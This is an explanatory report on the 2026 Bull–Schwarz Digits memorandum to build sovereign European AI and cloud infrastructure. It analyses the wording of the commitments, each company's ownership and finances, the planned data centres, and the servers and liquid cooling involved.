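# The Bull and Schwarz Digits agreement on European AI and cloud infrastructure

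## What did Bull and Schwarz Digits announce on 3 November 2026?

On 3 November 2026, Bull and Schwarz Digits announced a memorandum of understanding to build AI and cloud infrastructure under European control. Bull makes supercomputers and belongs to the French state. Schwarz Digits is the IT division of Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Under the plan, Bull would supply servers and AI software, and Schwarz Digits would supply the cloud service through which customers rent computing. The companies did not give a sum of money or a date.

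Bull and Schwarz Digits made the announcement at the German government's Digital Summit in Berlin, according to Stan (2026), in *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung am 2. und 3. November in Berlin* (2026) reports that a ministry spokeswoman had confirmed the dates and the venue, a hall complex in the Reinickendorf district. More than 1,000 guests from politics, business and research were due to attend, with AI as the main subject, according to *Regierung lädt zu Digitalgipfel*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had spoken on the first day. Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a comment for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, complained that the government had again talked about economic growth and the use of data and passed up a debate on regulating AI. The Franco-German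 plan for new computing infrastructure fit that focus on growth and data.

The two companies say they want to serve European organisations, above all in "regulated and strategic" industries, which they do not list. A July 2026 entry in Schwarz Digits' *Archive Press Information* gives some idea of which customers the company has in mind. In it, the company offers a cloud security service, developed with the American firm Zscaler, to public administration, defence, financial services and healthcare. Such customers hold patient files, bank records or military plans, and the law often restricts where they may keep this information and who may see it.

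### The basic terms

A cloud provider rents out computing over a network. A hospital that uses one pays for the processors, storage and software it uses in the provider's data centre instead of buying its own servers. Because the provider owns and runs the machines, it has a degree of control over whatever the hospital keeps there. Schwarz Digits' cloud, STACKIT, began in 2018 as an internal platform for the retail group and opened to outside customers in 2022, according to Kelly (2026) in *Bull and Schwarz Digits are teaming up to create a "Franco-German foundation"*, an article for the trade publication ITPro.

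Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to use, control and change its digital technology without another power being able to stop it. A sovereign cloud is rented computing whose data, operation and ownership are meant to stay under one jurisdiction, in this case that of the EU and its members. Keeping data in Europe does not guarantee this, because a data centre in Germany can belong to an American company, and American courts can give that company orders. Bull and Schwarz Digits say that sensitive data, infrastructure and operations would all remain under European jurisdiction and control.

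Bull's background is in high-performance computing (HPC), in which many tightly connected processors work on one large problem, such as a weather forecast. A cloud usually divides its machines among many customers with separate, smaller jobs. AI needs both arrangements, because training a large model keeps many processors on one task for weeks, while a finished model answers requests from thousands of users at once. Both kinds of work run mostly on accelerators, often called GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel.

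A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a preliminary statement of what two parties intend to do together, and it usually binds neither until they sign contracts. The German press release uses the word *Absichtserklärung*, a declaration of intent. The French version uses the firmer-sounding *accord*, agreement, followed by the English term in brackets. Le Monde Informatique's *Bull et Schwarz Digits s'allient pour développer un cloud souverain européen*, published the day after the announcement, describes the accord as preliminary and the cooperation as not yet formalised. The public knows the memorandum only through the press release, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of its clauses are binding.

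### How firm is each commitment?

The wording of the release therefore matters, and it differs between the German and French versions. Schwarz Digits issued the German text from its base in Bad Friedrichshall, and the Austrian press-release service APA-OTS carries it as *Bull und Schwarz Digits* (2026). Begeek carries the French text, datelined Paris and Berlin, as *Bull et Schwarz Digits, une alliance franco-allemande pour la souveraineté numérique* (2026). The table lists the verbs from both versions, in English translation, alongside what already existed on the day of the announcement.

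| Subject | German text | French text | Already in existence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STACKIT as the cloud, Bull's experience in AI and HPC | "will" contribute | "will" contribute | Yes |
| A joint "sovereign AI architecture" | "plan" to develop | "will" develop | No |
| Servers from Bull's factory in Angers | plain statement of fact | "would" | The factory, yes |
| BullSequana AI on the STACKIT Marketplace | "will" speed up availability | "will" speed up availability | The software, yes |
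| Servers on open industry designs | "plan" to develop together | "intend" to design together | No |
| SAP RISE integration | "is meant to" advance | "will" make possible | RISE with SAP on STACKIT, since September 2026 |
| Large HPC projects | "is meant to" advance | "will" make possible | No named project |
| Quantum computing | "sound out" possibilities | "explore" synergies | No joint work |

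The companies' firmest promises don't require either of them to build or buy anything. Schwarz Digits will contribute a cloud that it already sells, and Bull will contribute its experience.

The next firmest item is the listing of BullSequana AI, Bull's AI platform, on the STACKIT Marketplace, an online shop for STACKIT's customers. Both versions of the release treat the listing as a given and use the future tense for its effect, which is that companies and public bodies will get the platform sooner. This item looks the most likely to happen soon because the product already exists. Datacentre Solutions' *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* reports that Bull has agreed to install it for a customer there. The companies do not say whether the software would run on new Bull servers or on STACKIT's existing machines, and using the existing machines would add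 no European hardware.

The German and French versions of the announcement differ on whether Bull will build the servers in Angers. The German version uses the indicative: "Die Server werden im Bull-Werk in Angers gefertigt" ("The servers are made at the Bull plant in Angers"). The French version uses the conditional *s'appuieraient* to say that the servers "would rely" on Bull's manufacturing capacity, including the Angers factory. Press reports also differ, with Stan writing that Bull "would" build the servers there, Le Monde Informatique that it "could" use the site, and Kelly that it "will". Bull has just expanded the factory, at a cost of €80 million according to Tech.eu's *Bull's €80M factory expansion puts European supercomputing and startups in the spotlight* (2026). The French wording deserves more trust because Bull is a French company and owns the factory. The most likely reason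 for the conditional is that Bull would build the servers once somebody ordered them, and the companies have announced no order.

Loose translation explains these differences better than a hidden negotiation does, since the German version is the more cautious one on the joint architecture. In German the partners are "planning" to develop it, while in French they are simply developing it. Where the versions disagree, it is safer to rely on the weaker verb, because that is the most both companies have said in common. On that reading, the servers and the architecture, the two items that would cost substantial sums, are still plans.

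Both texts list further projects separately from these "first initiatives". The companies intend to design servers together to the standards of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware designs. They also want to work on large HPC projects, which they do not name, and on integrating SAP RISE, a package for running SAP's business software in a cloud. Schwarz Digits had already launched RISE with SAP on STACKIT on 8 September, and the partners do not explain what Bull would add.

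The last and weakest commitment is to explore together how quantum computing might be integrated. This requires Schwarz Digits only to discuss the subject. Bull was already pursuing it with another company. In April, Bull (2026) announced another memorandum, with the Dublin quantum computing company Equal1, to combine quantum machines with conventional supercomputers.

### The "Franco-German foundation"

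Kelly's headline introduced a phrase that is easy to misread, because a "foundation" can be a legal body with its own assets and board. The word often has that meaning in technology, where many open-source projects belong to a foundation. A reader could conclude that Bull and Schwarz Digits were setting up such a body.

Bernie Wagner, chief revenue officer of Schwarz Digits, said that the alliance with Bull establishes a "robust Franco-German foundation for enterprise AI". This meant a basis for further work; the companies were not setting up a legal foundation. The German release uses *Grundlage*, a basis or groundwork, rather than *Stiftung*, the word for a foundation in the legal sense. The French version uses the plural *bases*. *Grundlage* appears three more times in the German text, referring to the physical basis of European sovereignty, the basis for AI applications at scale, and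 the basis for later joint work in other fields.

Bull and Schwarz Digits remain separate companies that have agreed to pursue certain aims together. APA-OTS filed the release under keywords that include "Joint Venture", but the text describes no new firm, shareholding or common management. Bull (2026) called the arrangement "a Franco-German alliance" in the title of its English release, but an alliance is not a legal form.

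### What the companies left open

The announcement is quite different from a firm order, such as Bull's contract with NAISS, Sweden's national organisation for academic supercomputing. Under that contract, Bull will deliver a supercomputer for the Mimer AI Factory, a Swedish centre that gives small companies, public bodies and researchers access to AI computing. NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* puts the total value at around €30 million, including delivery, installation and maintenance. Sweden and EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, each pay half and will each allocate half of the machine's capacity. Bull names the hardware, its BullSequana XH3500 architecture, and undertakes to train the users.

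The announcement with Schwarz Digits includes nothing comparable. The companies state no investment or price, and they do not say which of them would pay for the servers. Schwarz Digits does not commit to buying any. It might order machines from Bull and rent out their capacity, as a cloud provider normally does, or Bull might keep ownership and supply computing as a service. The two arrangements would place the financial risk on different companies.

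The release also gives no number of servers or accelerators and no figure for electrical power, the usual measure of a data centre's size. The companies' description, "large-scale", could mean a few cabinets for a handful of ministries or a site with tens of thousands of chips. They give no date for the first server, the marketplace listing or a binding contract.

The partners name the factory in Angers but no data centre. STACKIT could house the machines in buildings it already uses, or the partners could need new buildings with their own power supply and cooling, which would take years longer. They also name no customer, unlike in the Swedish contract.

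The companies also say nothing about the accelerators. They mention European manufacturing capacity and software that Europeans design and develop, but make no similar claim about the chips. The chip supplier's identity is probably the most important fact they withheld, because the project's selling point is European control and the accelerators do most of the computing.

Indirect evidence suggests that the agreement is not generally exclusive. The release contains no promise by either side to work only with the other, and both have other partners. On 22 October, less than two weeks before the announcement with Bull, Schwarz Digits entered a strategic partnership with the Japanese technology group Fujitsu and with Fsas Technologies. Telecompaper's *Fujitsu, Schwarz, Fsas deliver sovereign IT infrastructure in Europe* describes an offer that combines STACKIT with Fujitsu's technology and computing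 infrastructure from Fsas. STACKIT thus gained two hardware partners in that time, and both announcements used the word "sovereign". Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, placed the deal "alongside other initiatives and ecosystems" in which Bull takes part across Europe. The agreement could still include an exclusivity clause for a narrow product, such as the jointly designed servers.

No contract, order or named customer had come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about what the companies are doing in private. On 24 November, Schwarz Digits' press archive had no entry about a follow-up with Bull, but it also had none about the 3 November memorandum, so it could be missing a later step too. A month is also a short time for two large companies to agree on prices, delivery dates and liability for a system they have yet to design.

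## Who are the two companies, and what does each gain?

Whether the memorandum leads to contracts will depend on what each company needs and how much its owner is willing to spend. Bull had revenue of about €720 million in 2025. The French state bought it in March 2026, mainly to keep military and scientific computing skills in France. Schwarz Digits has revenue of €2.2 billion, and its parent has revenue of €185.6 billion. The parent has announced data centres that could cost €16.6 billion and will need computing equipment.

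### How Bull came to belong to the French state

Bull is named after Fredrik Rosing Bull, a Norwegian engineer whose patents for punched-card machines led to the company's founding in Paris in 1931. It later moved into computers, and the American company General Electric took control of it in 1964. General Electric sold its computer business to Honeywell in 1970. The French state nationalised Bull in 1982 and later privatised it in stages. The French IT group Atos bought it in 2014.

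The French state's interest in Bull is partly military. Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, told Reuters that in the 1980s the United States stopped shipping supercomputers to the CEA, the French nuclear agency, and France turned to Bull for machines to simulate nuclear tests (*French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). France ended live tests in 1996 and has relied on simulation since. Bull still builds machines for nuclear weapons development, according to AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026).

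By 2024 the parent of this business, Atos, was in financial trouble. Atos (2024) announced on 25 November that it had received a first, non-binding offer from the state, at a time when it was restructuring its debts and raising €233 million from shareholders. The timing suggests that the government wanted to take the supercomputer business out of a weak company as much as it wanted to own it.

The sale took another sixteen months, and Atos kept two parts of the business. In June 2025 the state made a firmer offer of €410 million, including €110 million in earn-outs, which are paid only if the business meets agreed conditions. According to Atos (2025), that offer left out the Vision AI unit, which had contributed more than a third of the operating margin of the businesses originally under discussion. The two sides signed a purchase agreement on 31 July 2025. They later removed zData, a data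 consultancy, and cut the earn-outs to €104 million.

The sale closed on 31 March 2026 at an enterprise value of up to €404 million, and the state became the sole shareholder, according to Atos (2026). The fixed part of the price was therefore €300 million. Enterprise value includes a company's debts, so Atos may have received a different amount in cash. Even the full €404 million is about 56 cents for each euro of Bull's annual revenue. That is a low price for a technology company whose revenue had grown by 16% in a year, and it probably reflects thin profits. Neither Atos nor Bull gave a profit figure when announcing the completed sale.

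Three ministers explained the purchase in a statement from Bull (2026). Roland Lescure, the economy minister, called it a decisive step for French technological sovereignty and promised a competitive French and European range of products. Sébastien Martin, the junior minister for industry, said it would keep capabilities in France that the defence industry in particular needs. Anne Le Hénanff, the junior minister for AI and digital affairs, described it as a choice of strategic independence. None of them mentioned cloud computing. The plan with Schwarz Digits is compatible with their aims but goes beyond the reasons they gave for spending public money.

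### What Bull sells, and to whom

Bull has just over 3,000 staff, half of them in France, and operates in 32 countries. According to Atos, Bull has two divisions, one for high-performance computing (HPC) and quantum computing and one for business computing and AI. Bull designs and builds supercomputers, sells servers to companies and develops AI software. Its 300 data scientists help customers use AI.

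Public bodies place many of Bull's largest orders. Le Roux told Reuters that Bull had won 15 of the 18 tenders issued by EuroHPC. Finland's LUMI-AI, a €388 million system, is Bull's biggest contract so far and is worth more than half of its 2025 revenue. Bull is also building Alice Recoque, a French machine that will cost the French government and the EU €554 million.

Orders of this size make Bull's business uneven. A supercomputer keeps a factory occupied for months, and then Bull needs to win another tender in a market with few buyers. Industrial customers help somewhat. Airbus, for example, opened Bull-built machines in Toulouse and Hamburg in 2026 under a five-year deal. Press reports put the deal's value at close to €100 million. Bull disputes that figure but has not given another.

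Bull therefore wants to sell to companies that buy servers continually. In June, when it announced a manufacturing partnership with the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn, it described a strategy of selling to "neo-cloud providers and AI Factories" in Europe, India and Latin America (Bull, 2026). Neo-clouds are young companies that mainly rent out accelerators, and AI factories are publicly supported centres like Sweden's Mimer. STACKIT is an older, more general cloud than a typical neo-cloud, but Schwarz Digits will buy the same kind of equipment if it fills its planned data centres with AI servers.

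### Why a supermarket group built a cloud

Schwarz Group is an unlisted company based in Neckarsulm, in south-west Germany, which Dieter Schwarz built into Europe's largest retailer. A charitable foundation, the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, holds almost all of the capital. A separate partnership, Schwarz Unternehmenstreuhand, holds the voting rights, so the people who decide on investments answer to no outside shareholders. Foundations also appear lower in the group's structure. The German parliament's lobbying register lists Schwarz Digits IT KG as a "Stiftung & Co. KG", a partnership whose managing partner is a foundation (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

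Schwarz Group's *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 604,000 employees and revenue of €185.6 billion for the year to 28 February 2026, up 5.8%. Lidl's stores brought in €140.2 billion of that revenue and Kaufland's €36.7 billion. Schwarz Digits brought in €2.2 billion, about 1.2% of the total, but its revenue grew faster than the group's, by 15.8%.

The group began building its own cloud in 2018 in response to a practical problem, according to *Lidl, Kaufland, Cloud*, a September 2026 article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin. Reliability was probably one reason, since a chain with 14,500 stores constantly produces data on prices, stock and sales, and cannot trade if the systems that process the data fail. Another was probably that Amazon, the largest cloud provider, also competes in retail, so storing commercially sensitive data with it would have made the group dependent on a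 rival. The group also had enough computing work of its own to justify an alternative.

That internal work also made STACKIT easier to sell to others. By the time it opened to outside customers, it had run a very large retailer's systems for four years. A new cloud provider usually has to pay for servers before it has customers, but STACKIT had Lidl and Kaufland from the start. In slides for a talk to a German computer science association, Schwarz Digits (2025) described STACKIT as an economic platform for its own and its customers' computing.

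### How much of the business comes from outside?

Schwarz Group does not publish how much of Schwarz Digits' revenue comes from outside customers. The €2.2 billion figure is a poor guide because the division also provides IT for the group. Schwarz Digits had also run Lidl's online shop and the Kaufland Marketplace, but announced on 26 February 2026 that it would hand both back to the retailers (*Next evolutionary step*, 2026). The financial year ended two days later, so the published figure may still include them. The group says rising demand for STACKIT from German and European companies is a key driver of the division's growth, but gives no number.

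The accounts of individual companies give a little more detail. The table uses Schwarz Digits' *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026* (2026), which covers Schwarz Digits KG, and Schwarz Digits Cloud's *Jahresabschluss zum 28. Februar 2026* (2026), which covers the company called STACKIT until recently. Schwarz Digits KG appears to be a holding company, since much of its income and expense comes from companies it owns.

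| € million, year to end of February | Schwarz Digits KG, 2025 | Schwarz Digits KG, 2026 | Cloud company, 2025 | Cloud company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 142.2 | 72.0 | 41.6 (from 22 May 2024) | 109.4 |
| Staff costs | 14.4 | 26.0 | 25.8 | 78.9 |
| Fixed assets | 1,091.5 | 1,050.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Owners' capital | 438.6 | 2,554.8 | −40.7 | −150.2 |

The cloud company's loss more than doubled, although the earlier period lasted only about nine months. Its accounts do not list revenue separately but begin with a "gross result" of €69.7 million, which combines revenue with some of the costs of earning it. Staff costs alone exceeded that amount. Payments received for services not yet delivered rose from €2.8 million to €33.6 million, which suggests that customers are signing up for longer periods, but those customers could include Lidl and Kaufland.

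The cloud company has fixed assets of only €1.6 million, so it cannot own STACKIT's servers and data centres. Another part of the group presumably owns them and charges the company for their use. The company's loss of €109.4 million therefore depends partly on these internal prices, and STACKIT as a whole could be losing more or less. The accounts do show that the company needs its owner's support while it grows.

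Capital at Schwarz Digits KG rose by about €2.1 billion in a year when the company made a loss, which implies that the group put in roughly €2.2 billion. About €0.5 billion of this corresponds to a fall in the company's debts. Most of the rest was still in current assets, such as cash or short-term claims, at the end of February. The group's data-centre plans are the most likely use for the money, but the accounts give no purpose for it.

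### The data centres

The largest project is in Lübbenau, in the eastern German state of Brandenburg, where Schwarz Group is building an AI data centre on the site of a former power station. Euronews' *Eines der größten in Europa* (2026) puts the cost at €11 billion. Construction began in November 2025, when the group expected to complete the first stage by the end of 2027. The group says the site will be able to draw 200 megawatts of electrical power.

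The €11 billion budget works out at €55 million per megawatt. Buildings, power supply and cooling for a data centre commonly cost about €10 million per megawatt, so most of the budget is probably for servers and chips, unless it also covers later extensions beyond 200 megawatts. Bull could hope to supply servers but has no role in construction. A tenth of the budget would be €1.1 billion, about one and a half times Bull's 2025 revenue, but Bull would have to pay much of that to the makers of the accelerators. Schwarz Digits has not said that any Bull servers will go to Lübbenau.

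A second large data centre is at an earlier stage. On 27 August 2026 the group said it wanted to invest up to €5.6 billion by 2033 in the northern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, under a partnership with the state. Schwarz Gruppe's press release *Geplante Milliarden-Investition in Infrastruktur und Digitalisierung* describes the investment as planned, and the figure is a maximum, so the project could be much smaller.

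The two projects together could cost more than seven times Schwarz Digits' annual revenue, so the company could hardly finance them alone. The Schwarz Group as a whole can manage the burden. It invested around €9 billion in the last financial year and plans to invest more than €10 billion in the current one, about half of it in Germany. That budget also has to cover new stores, food factories and ships, so the data centres compete with the retail business for money.

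### Stakes in AI companies

Schwarz has also invested in the software that would run on these machines. Its best-known holding in this field is Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that develops language models. Schwarz Digits listed Aleph Alpha among its investments in February 2026, along with Wire, a secure messaging company. The group later planned to invest more in Aleph Alpha, according to a headline in Presseportal's *18 News von Schwarz Corporate Solutions KG* (2026), but this plan does not show how much of the company Schwarz now owns.

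The holding gives Schwarz Digits a reason to want more computing, because training AI models and running them for customers both require accelerators. It could also cause some friction with Bull. BullSequana AI would be sold in a marketplace whose owner has itself invested in AI software, and the two companies have not explained how their products would fit together. Schwarz Digits is used to such overlaps, since it also develops products with SAP, Google, ServiceNow and Salesforce.

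### What each side wants from the other

Both companies give public-spirited reasons for the alliance. In the release carried by APA-OTS, Le Roux says Bull wants to give European organisations technology they can deploy and control themselves. Bernie Wagner of Schwarz Digits says companies need both advanced computing and control over their data. The closest thing to a commercial motive in the release is a remark that demand for sovereign clouds is growing fast because of geopolitics, regulation and customers' wish for independence. What follows is therefore inferred from the companies' circumstances.

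Bull probably wants regular orders for its factory in Angers, which has just doubled its output and could double it again in 2027. The factory is busy with the Finnish and French supercomputers, and Le Roux says Bull has received more orders in 2026 than ever before, but it will need regular orders more once those machines are finished. A cloud company that added servers every year would give the factory work between tenders. Schwarz Digits would also be a useful reference customer, because other cloud companies may want to see Bull's machines working in a commercial data centre before ordering their own.

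Bull would also gain a sales channel. Companies could try BullSequana AI by renting it through STACKIT, without buying a Bull server. This would cost Bull little and could reach medium-sized German firms that have no reason to talk to a supercomputer maker. Rentals would bring in much less money than a large hardware order, at least at first.

Schwarz Digits has buildings to equip and less experience than Bull in this kind of computing. STACKIT grew out of running business systems for shops. Training a large AI model requires connecting thousands of accelerators and removing more heat than fans can easily handle. Bull has dealt with both problems in machines such as JUPITER, the German supercomputer that it calls Europe's most powerful, as Stan notes. Schwarz Digits would need years to hire a team with equivalent experience.

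Working with a European server maker could also help Schwarz Digits win government contracts. According to Germany's lobby register, the cloud company lobbies on the country's cloud strategy for public administration and on the "Deutschland-Stack", a planned set of common digital systems for the state. It asks for clear requirements that apply equally to all providers. If governments decide to consider where hardware comes from, a partnership with Bull would give STACKIT an advantage over competitors that buy all their servers from American or Asian brands.

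Bull has more at stake in the alliance than Schwarz Digits. It is one of around 600 partners that Schwarz Digits' *TECH 2026* (2026) counts in the company's "ecosystem", and one of at least two hardware partners after the October agreement with Fujitsu. An order worth €500 million would be a small part of the Lübbenau budget but the largest contract in Bull's history, so Schwarz Digits would have more bargaining power over price. Bull's main protection is that few European companies can offer the same thing. Le Roux told AFP that Bull is the only European company able to build computers suited to AI.

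### Two kinds of patient owner

Data centres and supercomputers take years to pay back their cost, and investors who want quick returns may lose interest before then. Both companies present their ownership as a solution. Bull describes the state as a long-term shareholder that ensures stability and continuity. Schwarz Digits says its cloud is sovereign partly because the company is free from the short-term interests of capital markets.

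The French state is unlikely to let Bull fail, because it needs the company for nuclear simulation. That reassures a customer who will depend on Bull for spare parts and repairs for a decade. But the state may not finance an expansion into cloud hardware. France has a strained public budget and elects a new president in April 2027, and the next government could have other priorities. Under EU state-aid rules, France would also generally need the European Commission's approval to put money into Bull on terms no private investor would accept.

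State ownership may also lead Bull to make decisions that do not suit Schwarz Digits. If Angers were short of capacity, the French government would probably want the CEA's machine finished before a German retailer's. Ministers have also promised jobs in France, which could make it harder for Bull to match the prices of manufacturers with cheaper plants. Le Roux is more optimistic and told AFP that separation from Atos had given Bull the agility to respond to a fast-changing market.

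Schwarz Group can move faster and has far more to spend. The cloud company's loss of €109.4 million equals about 0.06% of the group's revenue, and the group has no listed shares that could fall in price as a result. The cloud company is not relying on subsidies either, as it told the lobby register that it had received no public grant above €10,000 in the last financial year. The group has already backed the cloud project for eight years, from its start in 2018 to the current building programme.

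That patience depends on a few people and on the profits of two supermarket chains. The group would not have to justify a change of course to outside shareholders, and it lacks the French state's strategic need for supercomputers. If the cloud business did poorly, the group could complete the first stage at Lübbenau, cancel the rest and continue running its supermarkets. The division's management has already changed once in 2026, when joint chief executive Rolf Schumann left with immediate effect on 10 July after seven years and Christian Müller took sole charge, according to Schwarz Group's *Christian Müller, Co-CEO of Schwarz Digits, Assumes Overall Responsibility* (2026). The group said that the strategy would continue. Later that month Müller predicted strong growth and said "We have come to stay", according to dpa-AFX's *Schwarz-Digits-Chef rechnet mit kräftigem Wachstum* (2026).

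The greater near-term risk to the joint project comes from Schwarz Digits. The French state has already paid for Bull and has reasons to keep it whatever happens to the alliance. But Bull needs a buyer for its servers, and Schwarz Digits, the partner with the money and the buildings, can still equip those buildings with other companies' machines.

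## How would the joint system work, from the server to the software?

Most of the parts for the joint system are already on sale, but the two companies have not yet combined them. Bull sells servers, complete racks and an AI platform. Schwarz Digits rents out virtual machines and language models through STACKIT. The companies have not said which of Bull's machines would go into STACKIT or how Bull's software would run there, so any description of the joint system relies on the documentation of the separate products and some inference about how they would fit together.

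Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to question a language model about confidential loan files. An officer might ask whether a customer has ever missed a payment, and what the bank agreed to afterwards. The bank would need every layer in the table. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Schwarz Digits bringt Stackit in den Finanzsektor* (2026), one large banking group, DZ Bank, is testing STACKIT as an additional cloud platform, with pilot projects at its building society, Schwäbisch Hall. Those pilots may not involve AI.

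| Layer | Its job for the bank | Already exists | Still a plan or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | Run the language model | Bull servers with NVIDIA or AMD chips | Bull servers in STACKIT, a joint server design |
| Rack | Powers and cools the servers | Bull's XH3500 | Which rack STACKIT would use |
| Network | Moves data between servers and racks | InfiniBand, Ethernet, Bull's BXI | Which network the partners would choose |
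| Data centre | Supplies electricity, cooling and guards | STACKIT's present sites | A site for Bull's machines |
| Cloud software | Gives the bank its own virtual machines | STACKIT | A link between STACKIT and Bull's racks |
| AI platform | Finds the right files and runs the model | BullSequana AI, STACKIT's own AI services | BullSequana AI on the STACKIT Marketplace |
| Application | Shows the loan officer an answer | The bank's own software | No joint product |

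### Servers and the network between them

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which must fit in the fast memory attached to the accelerators. The largest model that STACKIT offers has 235 billion weights of one byte each, so it needs about 235 gigabytes. STACKIT's *Machine types* lists a server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The bank's model would fit on that one server, with room left for the text of the loan files.

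The bank could therefore start without any new hardware from Bull. Larger machines become useful when thousands of employees ask questions at once, the model is several times bigger, or a customer wants to train its own model. STACKIT's published list stops at the H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. NVIDIA has since released two newer generations, and Bull could help STACKIT add them.

Bull has several machines that could do this. Its BullSequana AI 600 series consists of ordinary rack-mounted servers with NVIDIA chips up to the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. These would add capacity but little else that STACKIT doesn't already have. The XH3500, the design Bull is supplying to Sweden, is a large cabinet with 38 slots for thin servers called blades. According to the XH3500's data sheet, Bull offers one blade with eight AMD accelerators and another with four NVIDIA Blackwell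 accelerators, and customers can change blades without replacing the cabinet.

The most likely candidate for a large AI cloud is the Vera Rubin NVL72. This rack-scale system is a cabinet of servers designed, cooled and sold as one machine, with 72 of NVIDIA's newest accelerators. Bull (2026) announced in June that it would sell the system under its own brand, with cloud providers among the intended buyers. Foxconn is to build the machines and run the first tests in the Czech Republic, and Bull is to assemble and validate them at the Angers factory mentioned in the memorandum. NVIDIA says the NVL72 is in full production, so the partners would not have to wait for a new design.

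Such a rack has about 21 terabytes of accelerator memory, based on the specifications in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a guide from Supermicro, an American server maker that sells the same system. That is 32 times as much as STACKIT's eight-chip server has. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would not fit in the older server's memory but would take up only a twentieth of the rack's.

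The connections between accelerators matter most in training. Each chip works on its own portion of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step, so one slow link can leave thousands of chips idle. NVIDIA's NVLink connects the 72 accelerators inside the NVL72. To connect racks, NVIDIA offers InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or its own version of Ethernet.

With the XH3500, customers can also choose BXI V3, a network that Bull developed. Each link carries 400 gigabits a second, enough to copy the 235-gigabyte model in about five seconds. The fastest InfiniBand option for the same cabinet carries twice as much. BXI would strengthen the partners' claim to offer European technology, but Bull did not mention it when announcing the NVL72. If the partners choose NVIDIA's newest rack, they will probably use NVIDIA's network too.

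### Why the racks need liquid cooling

A rack turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. The amount of water or air needed to remove that heat follows from a short formula:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per NVL72 rack. Coolant enters NVIDIA's servers at 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, so a rise of 10 °C is realistic. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,186 joules, so a 10-degree rise takes about 41,860. Dividing 227,000 joules a second by that figure gives a flow of about 5.4 kilograms, or 5.4 litres, a second, enough to fill a bathtub in half a minute. NVIDIA's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol and holds slightly less heat than pure water, so the real flow would be a little higher.

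Air has a specific heat of only about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius, and a cubic metre of it weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the same rack would need 19 cubic metres of air every second. The table gives the results for three racks, all with a 10 °C rise.

| Rack | Power | Water per second | Air per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's previous generation | 120 kW | 2.9 litres | 10 m³ |
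| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 5.4 litres | 19 m³ |
| Bull XH3500, maximum for computing | 264 kW | 6.3 litres | 22 m³ |

Fans would have to drive the air at around 50 kilometres an hour to pass 19 cubic metres a second through the front of a standard cabinet, which is 60 centimetres wide and about 2.2 metres high. The air would move faster still through the much narrower gaps between components. Letting the air warm by 20 °C would halve the flow needed, but the chips at the back would then sit in hotter air. NVIDIA considered air alone increasingly impractical even for its 120-kilowatt racks, because the air would have to be below freezing or move at near-gale speed.

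Direct liquid cooling (DLC) avoids this. Pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, the liquid carries the heat to an exchanger, and a separate water circuit takes the heat out of the building. Bull's XH3500 has no fans and accepts water as warm as 40 °C at the rack. German outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so large radiators outside can release the heat for most of the year without refrigeration, which saves electricity.

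Some servers sold as liquid-cooled still depend partly on fans. In Bull's AMD-based AI 642-H03, liquid removes up to 70% of the heat and air removes the rest. *Cooling System*, a guide for users of a Slovak supercomputer, puts the liquid share at about 97% for the XH3000, but does not cover its successor, the XH3500. A 227-kilowatt rack would release about 7 kilowatts of heat into the room if liquid removed 97%, and about 68 kilowatts if it removed 70%. STACKIT would need to know which figure applied before designing a hall.

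Bull and Schwarz Digits promise the highest energy efficiency, partly because of Bull's cooling. The Green500, which ranks supercomputers by how many calculations they perform per unit of electricity, supports part of this claim. Bull reports that the JUPITER supercomputer performs 63 billion calculations a second per watt (63 gigaflops per watt) and says it is the most efficient exascale machine in the Green500. Exascale machines can perform a quintillion calculations a second, which would take about 16 megawatts at JUPITER's reported efficiency.

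The ranking is less informative about a commercial AI cloud because it uses high-precision scientific arithmetic, while AI models mostly use shorter, less precise numbers. It also leaves out the electricity for cooling the building. Much of JUPITER's efficiency also comes from NVIDIA's chips. Bull has shown that it can build efficient machines around those chips, but any competitor selling the same NVL72 would start from nearly the same efficiency.

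### The data centres

Schwarz Digits will need buildings designed for this heat. In Lübbenau, it plans to feed server heat into the city's heating network from 2028, according to its *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025). Supermicro allots five megawatts to 16 NVL72 racks and their storage, networks and cooling. At that rate, the site's full 200 megawatts could power about 640 racks containing about 46,000 accelerators, but Schwarz Digits has not said it will use all the power this way.

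The cooling method for the planned data centre in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern is less clear. Oladimeji (2026), in *Schwarz Group Plans €5.6bn Data Center In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, Germany*, reports that the 240-megawatt site in Dummerstorf, near Rostock, could benefit from "free cooling", which uses outdoor air instead of refrigeration. This is different from air cooling, in which fans blow air through the servers. A data centre can combine free cooling with liquid-cooled servers, as NVIDIA recommends for its racks in cool climates.

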